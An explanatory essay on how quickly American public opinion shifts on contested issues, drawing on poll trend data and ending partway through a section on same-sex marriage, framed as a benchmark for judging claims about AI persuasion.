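# How fast mass public opinion changes on contested issues, and what that implies for persuasion by AI

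## How polls measure the speed of opinion change

Public opinion, as pollsters use the term, is the spread of answers that a population would give to a question, such as 55% in favour of a law, 38% against and the rest undecided. Gallup began asking Americans about their president's performance in 1935, and since then polling firms and universities have repeatedly put hundreds of questions to national samples. Researchers can calculate how fast opinion moved by comparing two polls that asked the same question at different times. Political scientists first wanted these speeds to find out whether the public is fickle or steady. The speeds are now also useful for judging what AI systems might do, since these systems can hold persuasive conversations with very large numbers of people. If someone claims that AI could turn a country's opinion on an issue within a year, we can compare that with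 how long opinion has taken to turn before.

The gap between two polls is easy to calculate but harder to trust, because it can come from differences in the questionnaires, sampling error or the choice of dates.

### Asking the same question twice

Pollsters track public opinion over time in two ways. In a repeated cross-section, they put the same question to a fresh sample each time. One example is the General Social Survey (GSS), which the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago has run since 1972. In a panel survey, they question the same people again. Hillygus and Snell (2015) explain in *Longitudinal Surveys* that panels show change within individuals, which gives researchers better evidence about causes. But people drop out of panels, so some survey organisations add new recruits. Elkasabi, Suzer-Gurtekin and Chen (2023) describe designs in which the returning members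 show individual change while the fresh sample helps to measure overall change.

To measure how opinion changes, polls have to ask the same question each time, because even small changes in wording can shift the results a lot. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from January 2003, when 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq. Only 43% favoured it when asked about military action "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties". Both figures come from the same survey, so the 25-point gap doesn't reflect a change in opinion over time.

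Question order also affects results. In October 2003 Pew Research Center found 37% in favour of legal agreements giving gay and lesbian couples the same rights as married couples when it asked about them before same-sex marriage, and 45% when it asked right after. A pollster who moved the marriage question first between two surveys would have recorded an eight-point gain in support even if nobody had changed their mind. Changing the mode of interview can also create false shifts. When Pew moved its American surveys from telephone to an online panel, between about 2014 and 2020, the change most disrupted trends on sensitive subjects and on questions where telephone respondents had volunteered answers such as "don't know".

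In *Is There Real Opinion Change?* (1994), Smith listed the biggest jumps in the GSS up to 1991, meaning changes of at least 10 points in one year or 15 points in two. He found 36 among roughly 2,600 intervals, and attributed ten of them to measurement alone and two more to a mixture of measurement and events. So up to a third of the largest jumps came at least partly from the questionnaire, even though the survey's staff tried hard to keep everything fixed. For instance, confidence in education shifted by about 18 points between 1974 and 1975. Smith traced this to context, because the staff had rearranged or moved the list of institutions that people were rating.

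### How big a gap is big enough

Even when two polls use the same questionnaire, their results can differ by chance because they sample different people. For a simple random sample, the standard error of a percentage (the typical distance between the sample's figure and the population's) is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share and n the number of people sampled. If each poll samples 1,000 people on a question that splits the population evenly, the standard error is 1.6 points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives the familiar margin of about 3 points either way, which should contain the true figure in 95 polls out of 100.

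For a change, both polls contribute error. Because the samples are independent, their variances add:

standard error of the difference = √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5/1,000) = 0.0224, or about 2.2 points.

Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.4 points, and a smaller change may be noise. Franklin (2002), in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*, shows that the margin for a change between two similar polls is 1.41 times the margin for one of them. He applies this rule to George W. Bush's approval rating, which fell from 36% in January 2007 to 32% in February in two polls of about 1,000 adults. The margin for that difference is 4.15 points, slightly more than the four-point fall. Approval may well have fallen, but these two polls cannot establish that it did.

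Simple random samples are rare. Some kinds of people are harder to reach, so pollsters count the answers of those they do reach more heavily, and this weighting makes the result less precise. Statisticians call the loss of precision the design effect. Langer Research's *MOE* gives an example: with a design effect of 1.5, a sample of 1,000 is only as precise as a simple random sample of 667, and the margin of error on a single percentage grows from 3.1 points to 3.8. By the same arithmetic, the margin for a change between two such polls grows from 4.4 points to about 5.4. Face-to-face surveys lose more precision because interviewers visit clusters of neighbouring households, and neighbours tend to resemble each other. With a design effect of 2, the margin for a change between two polls is 6.2 points.

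Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, two political scientists who collected decades of American polls for their 1992 book *The Rational Public*, used roughly this threshold, counting a change only if it reached six points. Barabas, in *Reassessing Public Opinion Stability*, objects to using one threshold for everything. With samples of 2,000 or more, a shift of four or five points can be statistically significant, and where opinion splits 90 to 10, a shift of two points can be enough. By his recalculation, opinion did change on many of the questions that the six-point rule classifies as stable. The objection is sound, but it concerns small changes, and large ones still meet the six-point threshold.

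Sampling is also only one source of error. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* cites an examination of 4,221 late-campaign polls whose actual margin of error was 6 to 7 points, about twice the figure usually advertised. This is less of a problem for measuring change when the same firm conducts both polls. If its method always reaches too few people of one kind, and their views differ from other people's by a constant amount, both polls contain the same error, and subtracting one result from the other removes it. Subtraction does not remove this error when the polls come from different firms.

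Measuring opinion change usually takes more than two polls. According to Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error in election polls*, two polls are almost never enough to reliably measure a change in an election race, but a series of polls moving in the same direction can be good evidence of one, even if no change from one poll to the next exceeds the margin of error.

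### Net change and the people underneath it

Cross-sections can show only net change, which is what remains after individual changes in opposite directions cancel out. A panel also shows the individual changes. The encyclopedia article *Panel Studies* describes a classic case from the 1948 presidential campaign, in which researchers asked 760 people in Elmira, New York, how they meant to vote, first in August and again in October.

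| August intention | October: Democrat | October: undecided | October: Republican | August total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 151 | 27 | 6 | 184 |
| Undecided | 12 | 102 | 22 | 136 |
| Republican | 17 | 54 | 369 | 440 |
| October total | 180 | 183 | 397 | 760 |

Two separate polls would have shown only that the Republican share fell by 5.7 points, the undecided share rose by 6.2, and the Democratic share barely changed. Interviewing the same people twice also showed that 138 of them, or 18% of the panel, changed their answer, which is three times the net shift. Most of them moved into or out of the undecided group, and only 23 switched from one party to the other.

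Net change is therefore the minimum share of people who changed their answers. If both samples contain the same people, a ten-point rise means that at least a tenth of them switched, and many more may have. Many people may still be persuadable when the total hardly changes, but shifting the total requires moving them in the same direction.

People can also change their answers without changing their minds. Some have no settled view and say whatever comes to them, so a panel can make them look like converts. In a comment printed with Smith's article, the sociologist Allen Barton argued that random answers from such people average out, so a steady total doesn't show how many respondents hold real opinions. He cites an analysis of American panels from 1956–60 and 1972–76 that put the genuine changers at 2% to 8% of respondents, and adds that separating them from the random answerers takes at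 least three rounds of interviews. Even then, the data have limits. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Keskintürk (2024) used simulations to examine how many people could have changed, and by how much, given the answers a panel records. They urge care with any claim about particular individuals.

### Percentage points and log odds

The usual unit for the speed of opinion change is percentage points per year. It is easy to understand, and percentages decide elections and referendums. But on this measure a rise from 10% to 20% equals a rise from 45% to 55%, though the first is arguably the bigger change because support has doubled.

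Measured in log odds, a rise in support from 10% to 20% is about twice as large as a rise from 45% to 55%. The odds of an opinion are the share of people who hold it divided by the share who do not, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, ln(p/(1 − p)). Going from 10% to 20% takes the odds from 1/9 to 1/4 and the log odds from −2.20 to −1.39, a gain of 0.81. Going from 45% to 55% takes the log odds from −0.20 to +0.20, a gain of 0.40.

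If the log odds of support rise at a constant rate of 0.1 a year, the share in support, p, rises by 0.1 × p × (1 − p) a year. That is 0.9 percentage points a year at 10% support, 2.5 at 50%, and 0.9 again at 90%, so support follows an S-shaped curve over time. The climb from 10% to 90% takes 44 years, including eight years to go from 10% to 20% but only four to go from 45% to 55%. An observer who started watching in the middle would think that something had sped opinion up, even though the log odds had risen at the same rate throughout.

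At least two mechanisms could produce this curve. Everyone may have a leaning somewhere on a scale and say yes once it passes a certain threshold. If most leanings are clustered together and drift steadily, few people cross the threshold at first, then many, then few. Opinion may also spread by contagion. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest form of social contagion as one of two states spreading from person to person. If each conversion needs a meeting between someone who holds the view and someone who does not, and people mix at random, the number of such meetings is proportional to p × (1 − p), which is the same formula. The curve can be a useful description even if neither explanation is true, and the formula does not rule out an opinion stalling at 60% or reversing.

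Log odds are misleading when support is close to 0% or 100%. A rise from 1% to 2% is a change of 0.70 in log odds, nearly as large as the change from 10% to 20%, but in a poll of 1,000 people the rise from 1% to 2% is a difference of ten respondents.

### Where the clock starts and stops

Here is an invented series, with a reading of support every two years.

| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
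|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support (%) | 30 | 31 | 30 | 33 | 42 | 47 | 46 | 48 | 50 | 49 | 50 |

The same polls can give four different rates of change, all correct, depending on the years compared. Support rose 20 points over the full 20 years, an average of 1.0 point a year. The average was 2.8 points a year from year 4 to year 10, and 4.5 from year 6 to year 8. From year 10 to the end it was 0.3, a figure someone could use to argue that the public had stopped listening.

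The fastest rates of opinion change will always be found over short periods. The rate over the full 20 years is the average of the ten two-year rates, so the fastest two-year rate can never be lower. Sampling error also inflates short-term rates more. Between two simple random samples of 1,000 people, chance alone can produce an apparent change of up to 4.4 points, which is 0.44 points a year if the polls are ten years apart but 4.4 points a year if they are one year apart.

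The GSS question on whether a person with an incurable disease has the right to end their life shows both. Approval rose from 39.2% in 1977 to 58.7% in 1991, or 1.4 points a year. Between 1989 and 1990 it rose 10.5 points, from 49.0% to 59.5%. Smith fitted a line through all the readings, and over those twelve months the line rose only 2.2 points, from 54.2% to 56.4%. The 1989 poll was probably too low and the 1990 poll too high.

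The right window depends on the question. A long window suits measuring how fast opinion usually moves, but it can hide short bursts of change. In the invented series, opinion never moved at 1.0 points a year for long; it stayed flat, changed quickly and then stayed flat again. Such bursts are better evidence of how fast opinion can move, provided that enough polls confirm them.

### Which questions get asked again

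Pollsters don't choose survey questions at random. Pew Research Center says it considers what is happening in the country and the world and what will matter to the public, policymakers and the media, while also updating its older trends. This is sensible for a polling organisation, but it skews any collection of trends toward issues on which opinion is more likely to change. Issues make the news when a war begins, a court rules or a party changes its line, which is also when people have most reason to revise their views. Pollsters ask about quieter subjects once and never again, so the trends leave out issues on which opinion stayed the same.

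Even large collections are patchy. Smith (1989), in *Liberal and Conservative Trends in the United States Since World War II*, assembled 455 series from more than a dozen survey organisations, with about eight readings each over an average of 15 years. Asking every question every year from 1945 to 1987 would have produced 19,565 readings, but he had 3,707, or 19%. Race and ethnicity made up 15% of the series and abortion 2%. Smith calls the collection non-representative. He also found that many of the largest changes came from short series, so he gave longer series more weight in some comparisons.

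As a result, collected trends probably overstate how fast opinion moves on an average issue. The distortion is probably milder for contested issues, because politicians and journalists are already talking about them. Surveys on a fixed timetable offer a partial check. The GSS, for example, has repeated many of its questions from round to round whether or not they were in the news, although someone still had to choose those questions initially.

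## Typical rates across hundreds of survey questions

On a typical question in America's long-running surveys, opinion has moved by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. At that rate, support for a proposal would take about four decades to rise by ten points. A few opinions have moved four times as fast for decades, and a few have jumped by ten points or more within a year. Researchers calculated these figures from whole archives of repeated questions, rather than from selected issues that had made the news.

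### How often opinion changes at all

*Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro, 1988) covers 1,128 policy questions that American pollsters asked at least twice between 1935 and the late 1980s. On 58% of them, opinion never changed by as much as six points, the paper's threshold for a significant change. Opinion on the rest changed significantly 556 times, more than once on some questions. Of those changes, 44% were smaller than ten points. Only 13% were as big as 20 or 30 points, and these usually took many years.

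These counts don't measure how fast opinion changed, because the time between two polls ranged from weeks to years. A question repeated after a month had little time to show a change, but if answers didn't change, it counts as stable just as it would after 20 years. Questions asked many times also had more chances to show a change than questions asked twice.

Page and Shapiro also counted how often opinion fluctuated, which they defined as making at least two significant changes in opposite directions within two years, or at least three within four years. Pollsters had asked 173 questions often enough to check, and opinion fluctuated on 31 of them, or 18%. The share may well be lower for quieter subjects, which pollsters ask about less often. But each change had to reach six points to count, so the 18% leaves out smaller reversals.

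On 80 policy questions that pollsters repeated after a few weeks or months, the first reading accounted for 85% of the variance in the second. Some policies have almost no supporters and others have almost no opponents, so the first reading can predict the second well even if opinion has moved. If the levels of support had a standard deviation of 20 points, the unexplained 15% of the variance would correspond to typical prediction errors of about 8 points (20 × √0.15), and sampling error accounts for only part of that.

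*Foreign Policy and the Rational Public* (Shapiro and Page 1988) found that American opinion on foreign policy was also fairly stable from the 1930s to the 1980s, although many scholars had thought the public too ill-informed to hold steady views on it. When opinion did change, it usually followed events that the media and policymakers had reported and interpreted.

The 58% share of stable questions is probably too high, because it leaves out smaller changes that Barabas found in part of the archive and in a second collection of trends from *Public Opinion Quarterly*. Including those changes would also make the typical change smaller. However, some of the six-point changes in the original count may be noise, since clustered face-to-face samples are less precise, and removing them would raise the share of stable questions.

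### Points per year

Researchers usually measure how fast opinion changes by the slope of a straight line fitted through all the readings for a question. Smith reports results for 137 GSS attitude trends that covered 15 years on average. In 34% of them, the readings varied no more than expected by chance. Another 26% followed a straight line, and 15% followed a line with extra bumps. The remaining 26% changed without a consistent direction. Where there was a linear trend, it averaged 1.1 points a year, and only 6% of these trends were faster than 2.5 points a year.

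His larger collection of 455 trends on liberal and conservative issues shows more movement. In that collection, 10% of the series were constant, 24% followed a straight line and 55% followed a line with bumps. The linear trends moved by an average of 1.3 points a year. Some of the extra movement probably comes from differences in measurement, because the collection combines polls from different organisations.

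Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, calculated slopes for a larger set of GSS questions, including those that showed no trend. He used all 483 attitude questions that the survey had asked at least three times over at least ten years between 1972 and 2016. He grouped the answers as roughly approval or disapproval and measured how fast the share approving rose or fell. The median change was 0.24 percentage points a year, and the mean was 0.34. On 95% of the questions, opinion changed by less than 0.97 points a year. Support for same-sex marriage, the subject of his paper, changed by 1.76 points a year.

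He did the same for 187 questions from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a series of academic surveys of citizens of voting age, covering 1952 to 2012. The median change was 0.27 points a year and the mean was 0.43. Part of the difference from the GSS comes from changes to the ANES questionnaire. In 2008 the ANES reversed the order of the answers to its question about trust in the media, and in 1986 it began asking about "the women's movement" instead of "the women's liberation movement". The GSS has kept its wording more consistent, so its figures are more reliable.

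The subject of a GSS question made surprisingly little difference to how fast opinion changed. Attitudes about race, religion, government and abortion all moved at an average of 0.30 to 0.35 points a year. Only the six questions about gay rights stood out, at an average of 1.01. Abortion has been among the most bitterly contested issues in American politics, yet opinion on it moved no faster than opinion on other subjects. Intense debate evidently doesn't guarantee that opinion will change, perhaps because the two sides' arguments offset each other.

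Rosenfeld's results also fit the older count of stable questions. His GSS questions had run for 25 years on average, yet the median change between the first and last readings was only 5.4 points. More than half of the questions would therefore have fallen short of the older count's six-point threshold for change.

#### Why the averages differ

Smith's average of 1.1 points a year is more than three times Rosenfeld's mean of 0.34, although both used the GSS. Most of the gap arises because Smith averaged only the questions with a linear trend, which were 41% of the total. If the other 59% had no slope, the average over all 137 questions would be 0.41 × 1.1, or 0.45 points a year.

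The earlier series were also shorter, averaging 15 years rather than 25, and shorter series tend to show faster change. The periods differ too. Smith published the analysis of the 137 trends in 1980, so a typical 15-year series must have begun by the mid-1960s. In ANES data from those years, Rosenfeld found that attitudes to racial integration changed at some of the fastest rates on record.

Low averages can also hide fast movement that later reversed. Suppose support for a law rises by 20 points in ten years and falls by 20 in the next ten. The best-fitting straight line through those readings is flat, so the method records no change, although opinion moved at two points a year throughout. Rosenfeld acknowledges this limitation and gives an extreme case, in which the share of Americans who named civil rights or race as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% to 50% during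 1963, then fell below 20% by 1965.

Support for legalising marijuana is a milder example. It rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s and climbed sharply after 1990. Measured in log odds from 1988, it moved slightly faster than support for same-sex marriage (0.068 a year against 0.066), but measured from the 1970s it was clearly slower.

The choice of questions lowers the average rates further. Rosenfeld included only questions asked at least three times over at least ten years, which left out controversies that flared up and died away. He did this partly to exclude questions whose subject was changing, such as the Vietnam War. His rates therefore describe lasting issues and may be too low for a new one.

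Sampling error has the opposite effect. Because he ignored whether each slope was up or down, random errors could not cancel out across questions. If opinion on an evenly divided question never moved, three polls of 1,500 people each, taken five years apart, would still show an average slope of about 0.15 points a year in one direction or the other by chance. Most of his questions had longer series and therefore less noise, but some of the slowest changes he recorded were probably noise.

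For a closely divided issue, log odds give a better idea than percentage points of how long a shift in opinion takes. The median GSS attitude moved by 0.014 a year in log odds, and the attitude at the 95th percentile moved by 0.047. Going from 45% to 55% support takes a change of 0.40, which is 29 years at the median rate and between eight and nine at the faster one. The same calculation in percentage points gives 42 years and ten years. The log-odds times are approximate because Rosenfeld calculated his log odds from all the answer categories, not just approval and disapproval.

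### The largest short-term changes

Averages over decades are a poor guide to how much opinion can change in a single year. The best evidence on that is Smith's list of the 36 largest jumps in the GSS. In all but three, opinion moved ten points a year or more, the usual threshold for calling a change abrupt. Smith assigned each jump a main cause.

| Main cause | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 14 | Confidence in banks fell by 12 points between 1990 and 1991, amid financial scandals |
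| Measurement | 10 | Answers about religious experience shifted when the question appeared alongside others about the paranormal |
| A longer trend | 4 | Support for a volunteer army over a draft rose by 14 points between 1982 and 1983 |
| Economic and presidential cycles | 4 | Support for more welfare spending fell by 11 points as the 1975 recession ended |
| Events and measurement together | 2 | Agreement that people don't care about others moved in 1974, when the question followed others that recalled the Watergate scandal |
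| Unknown | 2 | A change in views on divorce law between 1977 and 1978 |

Eleven of the fourteen event-driven jumps followed foreign events, including the largest, a 27-point rise in confidence in the military around the 1991 Gulf War. Smith gives two reasons. Military and diplomatic conditions can change suddenly and massively, and people cannot observe them directly as they can prices or crime, so they depend on what the media and leaders tell them.

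Few of the 36 concern policy. Thirteen measure confidence in institutions, and most of the others measure feelings about foreign countries, expectations of war or views of other people. These opinions can change quickly when the thing people are judging changes. After a presidential scandal, for example, people can lose confidence in the presidency without changing their views on what government should do.

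By a strict count, only seven of the jumps concern what the government should do or the law should allow. Three changes in support for defence spending followed wars and foreign crises, and the change on welfare followed the economy. The jump in approval of suicide for the incurably ill was mostly sampling error around a slower trend, and Smith could not explain the jump on divorce.

The remaining case is the draft. The share of Americans who preferred a volunteer army to conscription rose from 55.7% in 1982 to 70.0% in 1983 and 76.3% in 1984, a gain of more than 20 points in two years. Smith considers this change real because Americans' opinion of the quality of their soldiers rose sharply at the same time. It is the only policy jump on the list that he considers real but does not attribute to a war, a foreign crisis or a recession. The GSS never ran more than once a year, so it may have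 missed jumps in other policy opinions that reversed between surveys.

Opinion can move even faster on questions about how leaders are performing or which issues matter most. Smith reports that presidential approval occasionally swings by 12 to 16 points between polls a week or two apart. Richard Nixon's approval fell from 67% in January 1973 to 25% early the next year. The share of people naming a particular issue as the country's most important problem can change by 20 points in a month. These questions don't measure how fast the public changes its mind about a policy, and Page and Shapiro exclude the popularity of presidents and candidates from their claim that opinion is stable.

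The causes in the table are also less certain than the sizes of the jumps. Smith assigned them after seeing the data, and one can nearly always find an important event close to a large change. The same problem affects Page and Shapiro, who examined the history behind their 556 changes and thought very few were hard to explain. But earlier researchers had already proposed the same explanation for almost every jump on Smith's list.

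### Opinion that swings back and opinion that keeps going

On some issues, opinion shifts constantly but ends up where it began. The leading explanation is the thermostatic model, which the political scientist Christopher Wlezien proposed in 1995. In this model, people want a certain amount of government action, much as they want a room at a certain temperature. They ask for less when policy goes past that point and more when it falls short.

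Coggins, Stimson and colleagues, in *Beyond the Thermostat*, show how this can move a poll without changing anyone's preferences. Suppose a third of the public wants at least as much government as the Democrats would provide, another third wants no more than the Republicans would provide, and the last third wants something in between. Pollsters ask whether government should do more or less than it does now. Under a Democratic president, only the first third answers "more". When a Republican takes office and cuts back, the middle third switches from "less" to "more", which raises the share answering "more" from 33% to 67%.

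Real swings are much smaller, because policy changes gradually and many people think current policy is about right. But the example shows that a change in a poll is not always due to persuasion. A question about whether government should do more or less measures the gap between what people want and what they think they are getting, so a change in either can change the answers.

Wlezien's original model assumes that people notice what government does, such as how much it spends, but there is evidence that most people pay little attention to politics. Coggins and colleagues suggest that people guess what government is doing from which party holds the White House and roughly what that party stands for. For example, the public saw Barack Obama's health-care law as decidedly liberal because Democrats had passed it, even though it relied on private insurers and resembled a plan by the Republican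 Mitt Romney.

To test this, the researchers took 364 survey questions that pollsters had asked 7,693 times in total, up to 2010. They grouped the questions by topic and combined them into 66 yearly indexes of liberal opinion. They calculated how far each index moved away from the president's party in an average year.

On 20 of the 21 long-running issues that regularly divide the parties, opinion moved away from the president's party, and on about half of these the movement was statistically significant. The median rate was 0.46 points a year, with 0.69 for taxation, 0.44 for abortion and 0.40 for handgun control. Opinion on defence moved much faster, at 2.39 points a year. At the median rate, opinion moves less than four points during an eight-year presidency, then starts to move back if the other party wins. The average of these partisan issues had no long-run trend distinguishable from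 zero.

They found no such reaction on ten issues where the parties seldom disagree consistently, including education, crime and space exploration. This counts against Wlezien and Stuart Soroka's alternative explanation, that the public responds on issues it considers important. Social Security and crime matter to many people, but opinion on them didn't follow the thermostatic pattern.

One weakness of the evidence is that the researchers sorted the issues into groups by their own judgement, although they say they didn't base the groups on the results. Another is that the test can't distinguish a reaction to policy from other things that tend to build up during a presidency, such as scandals or boredom with the party in power. Still, 20 out of 21 is very unlikely to be luck, even allowing for some overlap between the topics.

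By contrast, support for equality kept rising whichever party was in power, by 0.35 points a year for black Americans (1947–2010), 0.44 for women (1973–2008) and 0.68 for gay people (1978–2010). Coggins and colleagues attribute these trends to social movements, changing norms and the arrival of new generations, which changed what people actually wanted. These modest rates add up because little of the movement reverses. At 0.35 points a year, support for racial equality gained about 22 points in 63 years.

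The same four researchers, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, developed the argument in a book, *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*. They propose that virtually all opinion change in American politics follows one of three patterns: reaction against the president's party, drift on issues that don't divide the parties, and long cultural shifts. On issues that follow the first two patterns, they argue, opinion moves around but after fifty years is roughly where it started. Most of the policy issues that pollsters ask about divide the parties, so lasting change is the exception.

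The thermostat also complicates efforts to move opinion. A campaign may win over the public and get its policy adopted, then lose support on survey questions about going further, because some supporters now have what they wanted. A poll taken just before the policy changed would overstate how much opinion had permanently shifted.

### Benchmark rates

The rates below are all American, and the most recent data are from 2016. According to Coggins and colleagues, Soroka and Wlezien also found the thermostatic pattern in Britain and Canada, though its strength varied between countries. That is a reason to expect similar back-and-forth movement elsewhere, but not necessarily at the same typical speed.

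The median is the natural benchmark for claims about lasting change on an issue picked at random. Smith's averages for trending questions are a fairer benchmark when opinion is already moving steadily in one direction. Changes of ten points within a year have happened on very few policy questions, usually during a war, a foreign crisis or a turn in the economy.

| What moved | Points a year | Years to move ten points | Source |
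|---|---|---|---|
| Median GSS attitude, 1972–2016 | 0.24 | 42 | Rosenfeld |
| Median ANES attitude, 1952–2012 | 0.27 | 37 | Rosenfeld |
| Mean GSS attitude | 0.34 | 29 | Rosenfeld |
| Support for equality (race, women, gay people) | 0.35 to 0.68 | 15 to 28 | Coggins and colleagues |
| Partisan issues, away from the president's party (median) | 0.46 | Tends to reverse when the other party wins | Coggins and colleagues |
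| GSS attitude at the 90th percentile | 0.79 | 13 | Rosenfeld |
| GSS attitude at the 95th percentile | 0.97 | 10 | Rosenfeld |
| GSS questions with a linear trend (mean) | 1.1 | 9 | Smith |
| Liberal–conservative questions with a linear trend (mean) | 1.3 | 8 | Smith |
| GSS attitude at the 99th percentile | 1.53 | 7 | Rosenfeld |
| The 36 largest short-term GSS changes, including measurement artefacts | 8 to 27 | About 1 or less | Smith |

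## Same-sex marriage and other moral issues

Support for same-sex marriage has changed more than any other attitude in the GSS, and its rise of 1.76 points a year was faster than the change in 99% of the others. It still took 26 years to rise from about a quarter of the public to about seven in ten, though people who think public opinion can change quickly often cite it as an example. Among other moral issues, approval of interracial marriage rose for six decades, support for legal marijuana rose, fell and rose again, and opinion on abortion stayed almost level.

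### The rise in support for same-sex marriage

In 1988 the GSS asked Americans whether same-sex couples should have the right to marry, and 11.6% agreed. It didn't repeat the question until 2004. By 2016, 59.2% agreed, a gain of 47.5 points in 28 years, or 1.7 points a year. Rosenfeld's figure of 1.76 is slightly higher because he used all the readings, not just the first and last. He counted people who neither agreed nor disagreed as non-supporters, and leaving them out would have made the rise look faster.

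Gallup's series has more readings, so it shows how the pace of change varied. In March 1996, 27% of respondents said the law should recognise same-sex marriages as valid, with the same rights as traditional ones. Gallup has asked the same question every year since 2004.

| Period | Support at start (%) | Support at end (%) | Points a year | Log odds a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 27 | 42 | 1.8 | 0.083 |
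| 2004–2009 | 42 | 40 | −0.4 | −0.017 |
| 2009–2018 | 40 | 67 | 3.0 | 0.124 |
| 2018–2023 | 67 | 71 | 0.8 | 0.037 |
| 2023–2026 | 71 | 65 | −2.0 | −0.092 |

These periods start and end at turning points, which exaggerates the differences between them. Moving the third period by one year, to 2010–2019, cuts its rate from 3.0 points a year to 2.1.

Support that followed an S-shaped curve would also rise fastest around 50%, but that explains only part of the acceleration. The log odds rose about one and a half times as fast in 2009–2018 as in 1996–2004, and didn't rise between 2004 and 2009. The speed-up was milder in the GSS, where the log odds rose by 0.079 a year from 1988 to 2008, when support was 39%, and by 0.102 a year from 2008 to 2016.

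Support for same-sex marriage rose fastest in the year from May 2010 to May 2011, from 44% to 53%. Gallup's *For First Time, Majority of Americans Favor Legal Gay Marriage* (2011) reports that this was the largest year-to-year increase in the series and occurred entirely among Democrats and independents. Nine points is about twice the margin of error for a change between two polls of 1,000 people, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. But support fell to 48% in December 2011 and was 50% the following May, so the May 2011 sample may have been unusually liberal. Gallup's *LGBTQ+ Rights* shows that the share who thought gay relations should be legal also rose between the May 2010 and May 2011 polls, from 58% to 64%.

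Estimates of the rate of change are more reliable over a longer period. In the fastest five years, from May 2010 to May 2015, support for same-sex marriage rose from 44% to 60%, an average of 3.2 points a year.

### The fall since 2023

Support for same-sex marriage fell from 71% in May 2023 to 65% in May 2026. *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports that Gallup interviewed 1,001 adults for the latest poll, with a margin of error of 4 points. The formula for simple random samples would give a margin of 3.1 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.7. If the 2023 poll had the same sample size and design effect, the margin of error for the 6-point drop is about 5.3 points.

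The six-point fall is therefore larger than sampling error alone would usually produce, though not by much. It is also the difference between the highest reading and the lowest recent one. It is fairer to average three polls on each side, which gives 70.7% for 2021–2023 and 67.3% for 2024–2026, a gap of 3.3 points with a margin of error of about 3.0. Support has probably fallen, but the size of the fall is uncertain. Support also fell by six points between 2007 and 2008, when Gallup asked only half its sample the question, and it reached new highs a few years later.

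Most of the fall is among Republicans. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), their support dropped from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, while Democrats stayed at 87% and independents fell six points to 67%. If each poll included about 300 Republicans, the margin of error for the change in their support is roughly ten points, so their 18-point drop is well outside it, but the change among independents is not. If 30% of adults are Republicans, their drop alone would lower the national figure by about five points.

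Republicans' support fell by 4.5 points a year, faster than national support rose in any five-year period. Some of this decline may come from people changing parties, since a supporter of same-sex marriage who stops identifying as a Republican lowers the Republican figure without changing his mind. Repeated cross-sectional surveys sample different people each time, so they can't distinguish people who left the party from Republicans who stopped supporting same-sex marriage.

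Republican support began to fall before the decline was visible in the national total. Gallup's *U.S. Same-Sex Marriage Support Holds at 71% High* already put it at 49% in 2023. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux report that the Southern Baptist Convention called in 2025 for the reversal of the ruling that legalised same-sex marriage nationwide, and that lawmakers in at least 11 states recently introduced measures calling for a ban. These events may have prolonged the decline, but they are unlikely to have caused it because it had already begun.

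Gallup points to conservative leaders' long-running campaign against diversity programmes as one explanation for the fall in support for same-sex marriage. The dispute over transgender rights may also have lowered support, given that the share of Republicans who call changing one's gender morally acceptable fell from 22% in 2021 to 5% in 2026. The thermostatic model, which predicts a liberal shift under a Republican president, fits poorly because support for same-sex marriage kept falling after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

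### Clinton's 1992 campaign

Rosenfeld offers two explanations for the long rise, and the first concerns Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign. His evidence comes from a GSS question, asked since 1973, about whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong. Answers correlate closely with views on same-sex marriage. In 2006, 13% of those who answered "always wrong" wanted same-sex marriage to be legal, compared with 84% of those who answered "not wrong at all".

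Americans grew slightly more hostile to same-sex relations for most of two decades. The share calling them "always wrong" rose from 74% in 1980 to 77.4% in 1991, then fell 11.3 points to 66.1% in 1993. Even if each survey had only 1,000 respondents and a design effect of 2, the margin of error for the change would be about 6 points, so the drop is very unlikely to be noise.

Clinton had promised to end the ban on gay people in the military, and in his televised speech accepting the Democratic nomination he listed gay Americans among the groups that politicians had wrongly treated as outsiders. Until then, almost every national leader who mentioned gay people had done so with hostility. When people use a leader's public position as a guide to their own, political scientists call that position an elite cue. They expect such cues to matter most where people have no personal experience. Most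 Americans at the time did not knowingly have a gay friend, so a friendly cue from a presidential candidate could have had an unusually large effect.

The turn also came at about the same time for people aged about 20, 40 and 60. This pattern, which researchers call a period change, means the arrival of more liberal young adults can't be the whole explanation. Rosenfeld cites an estimate that such generational turnover accounts for less than half of the liberalisation.

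But anything else that reached people of all ages between the 1991 and 1993 surveys would produce the same pattern, and Rosenfeld calls the coincidence suggestive rather than proof. Clinton's later actions also fit the explanation poorly. He accepted a policy that required gay soldiers to hide their sexuality, and in 1996 he signed a law denying federal recognition to same-sex marriages. If opinion depended heavily on cues from the president, these actions should have slowed or reversed the trend, yet it continued. A better test would compare the parties, since a cue from Clinton should have moved Democrats most.

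### Knowing someone gay

The second explanation is personal contact. Polls for *Newsweek* found that 22.6% of Americans had a gay or lesbian friend or acquaintance in 1985 and 67.0% did in 2008, a rise of 1.9 points a year. The number of gay people almost certainly did not triple in that time, so Rosenfeld concludes that many more had come out to those around them, partly because the AIDS epidemic had pushed gay men to organise politically.

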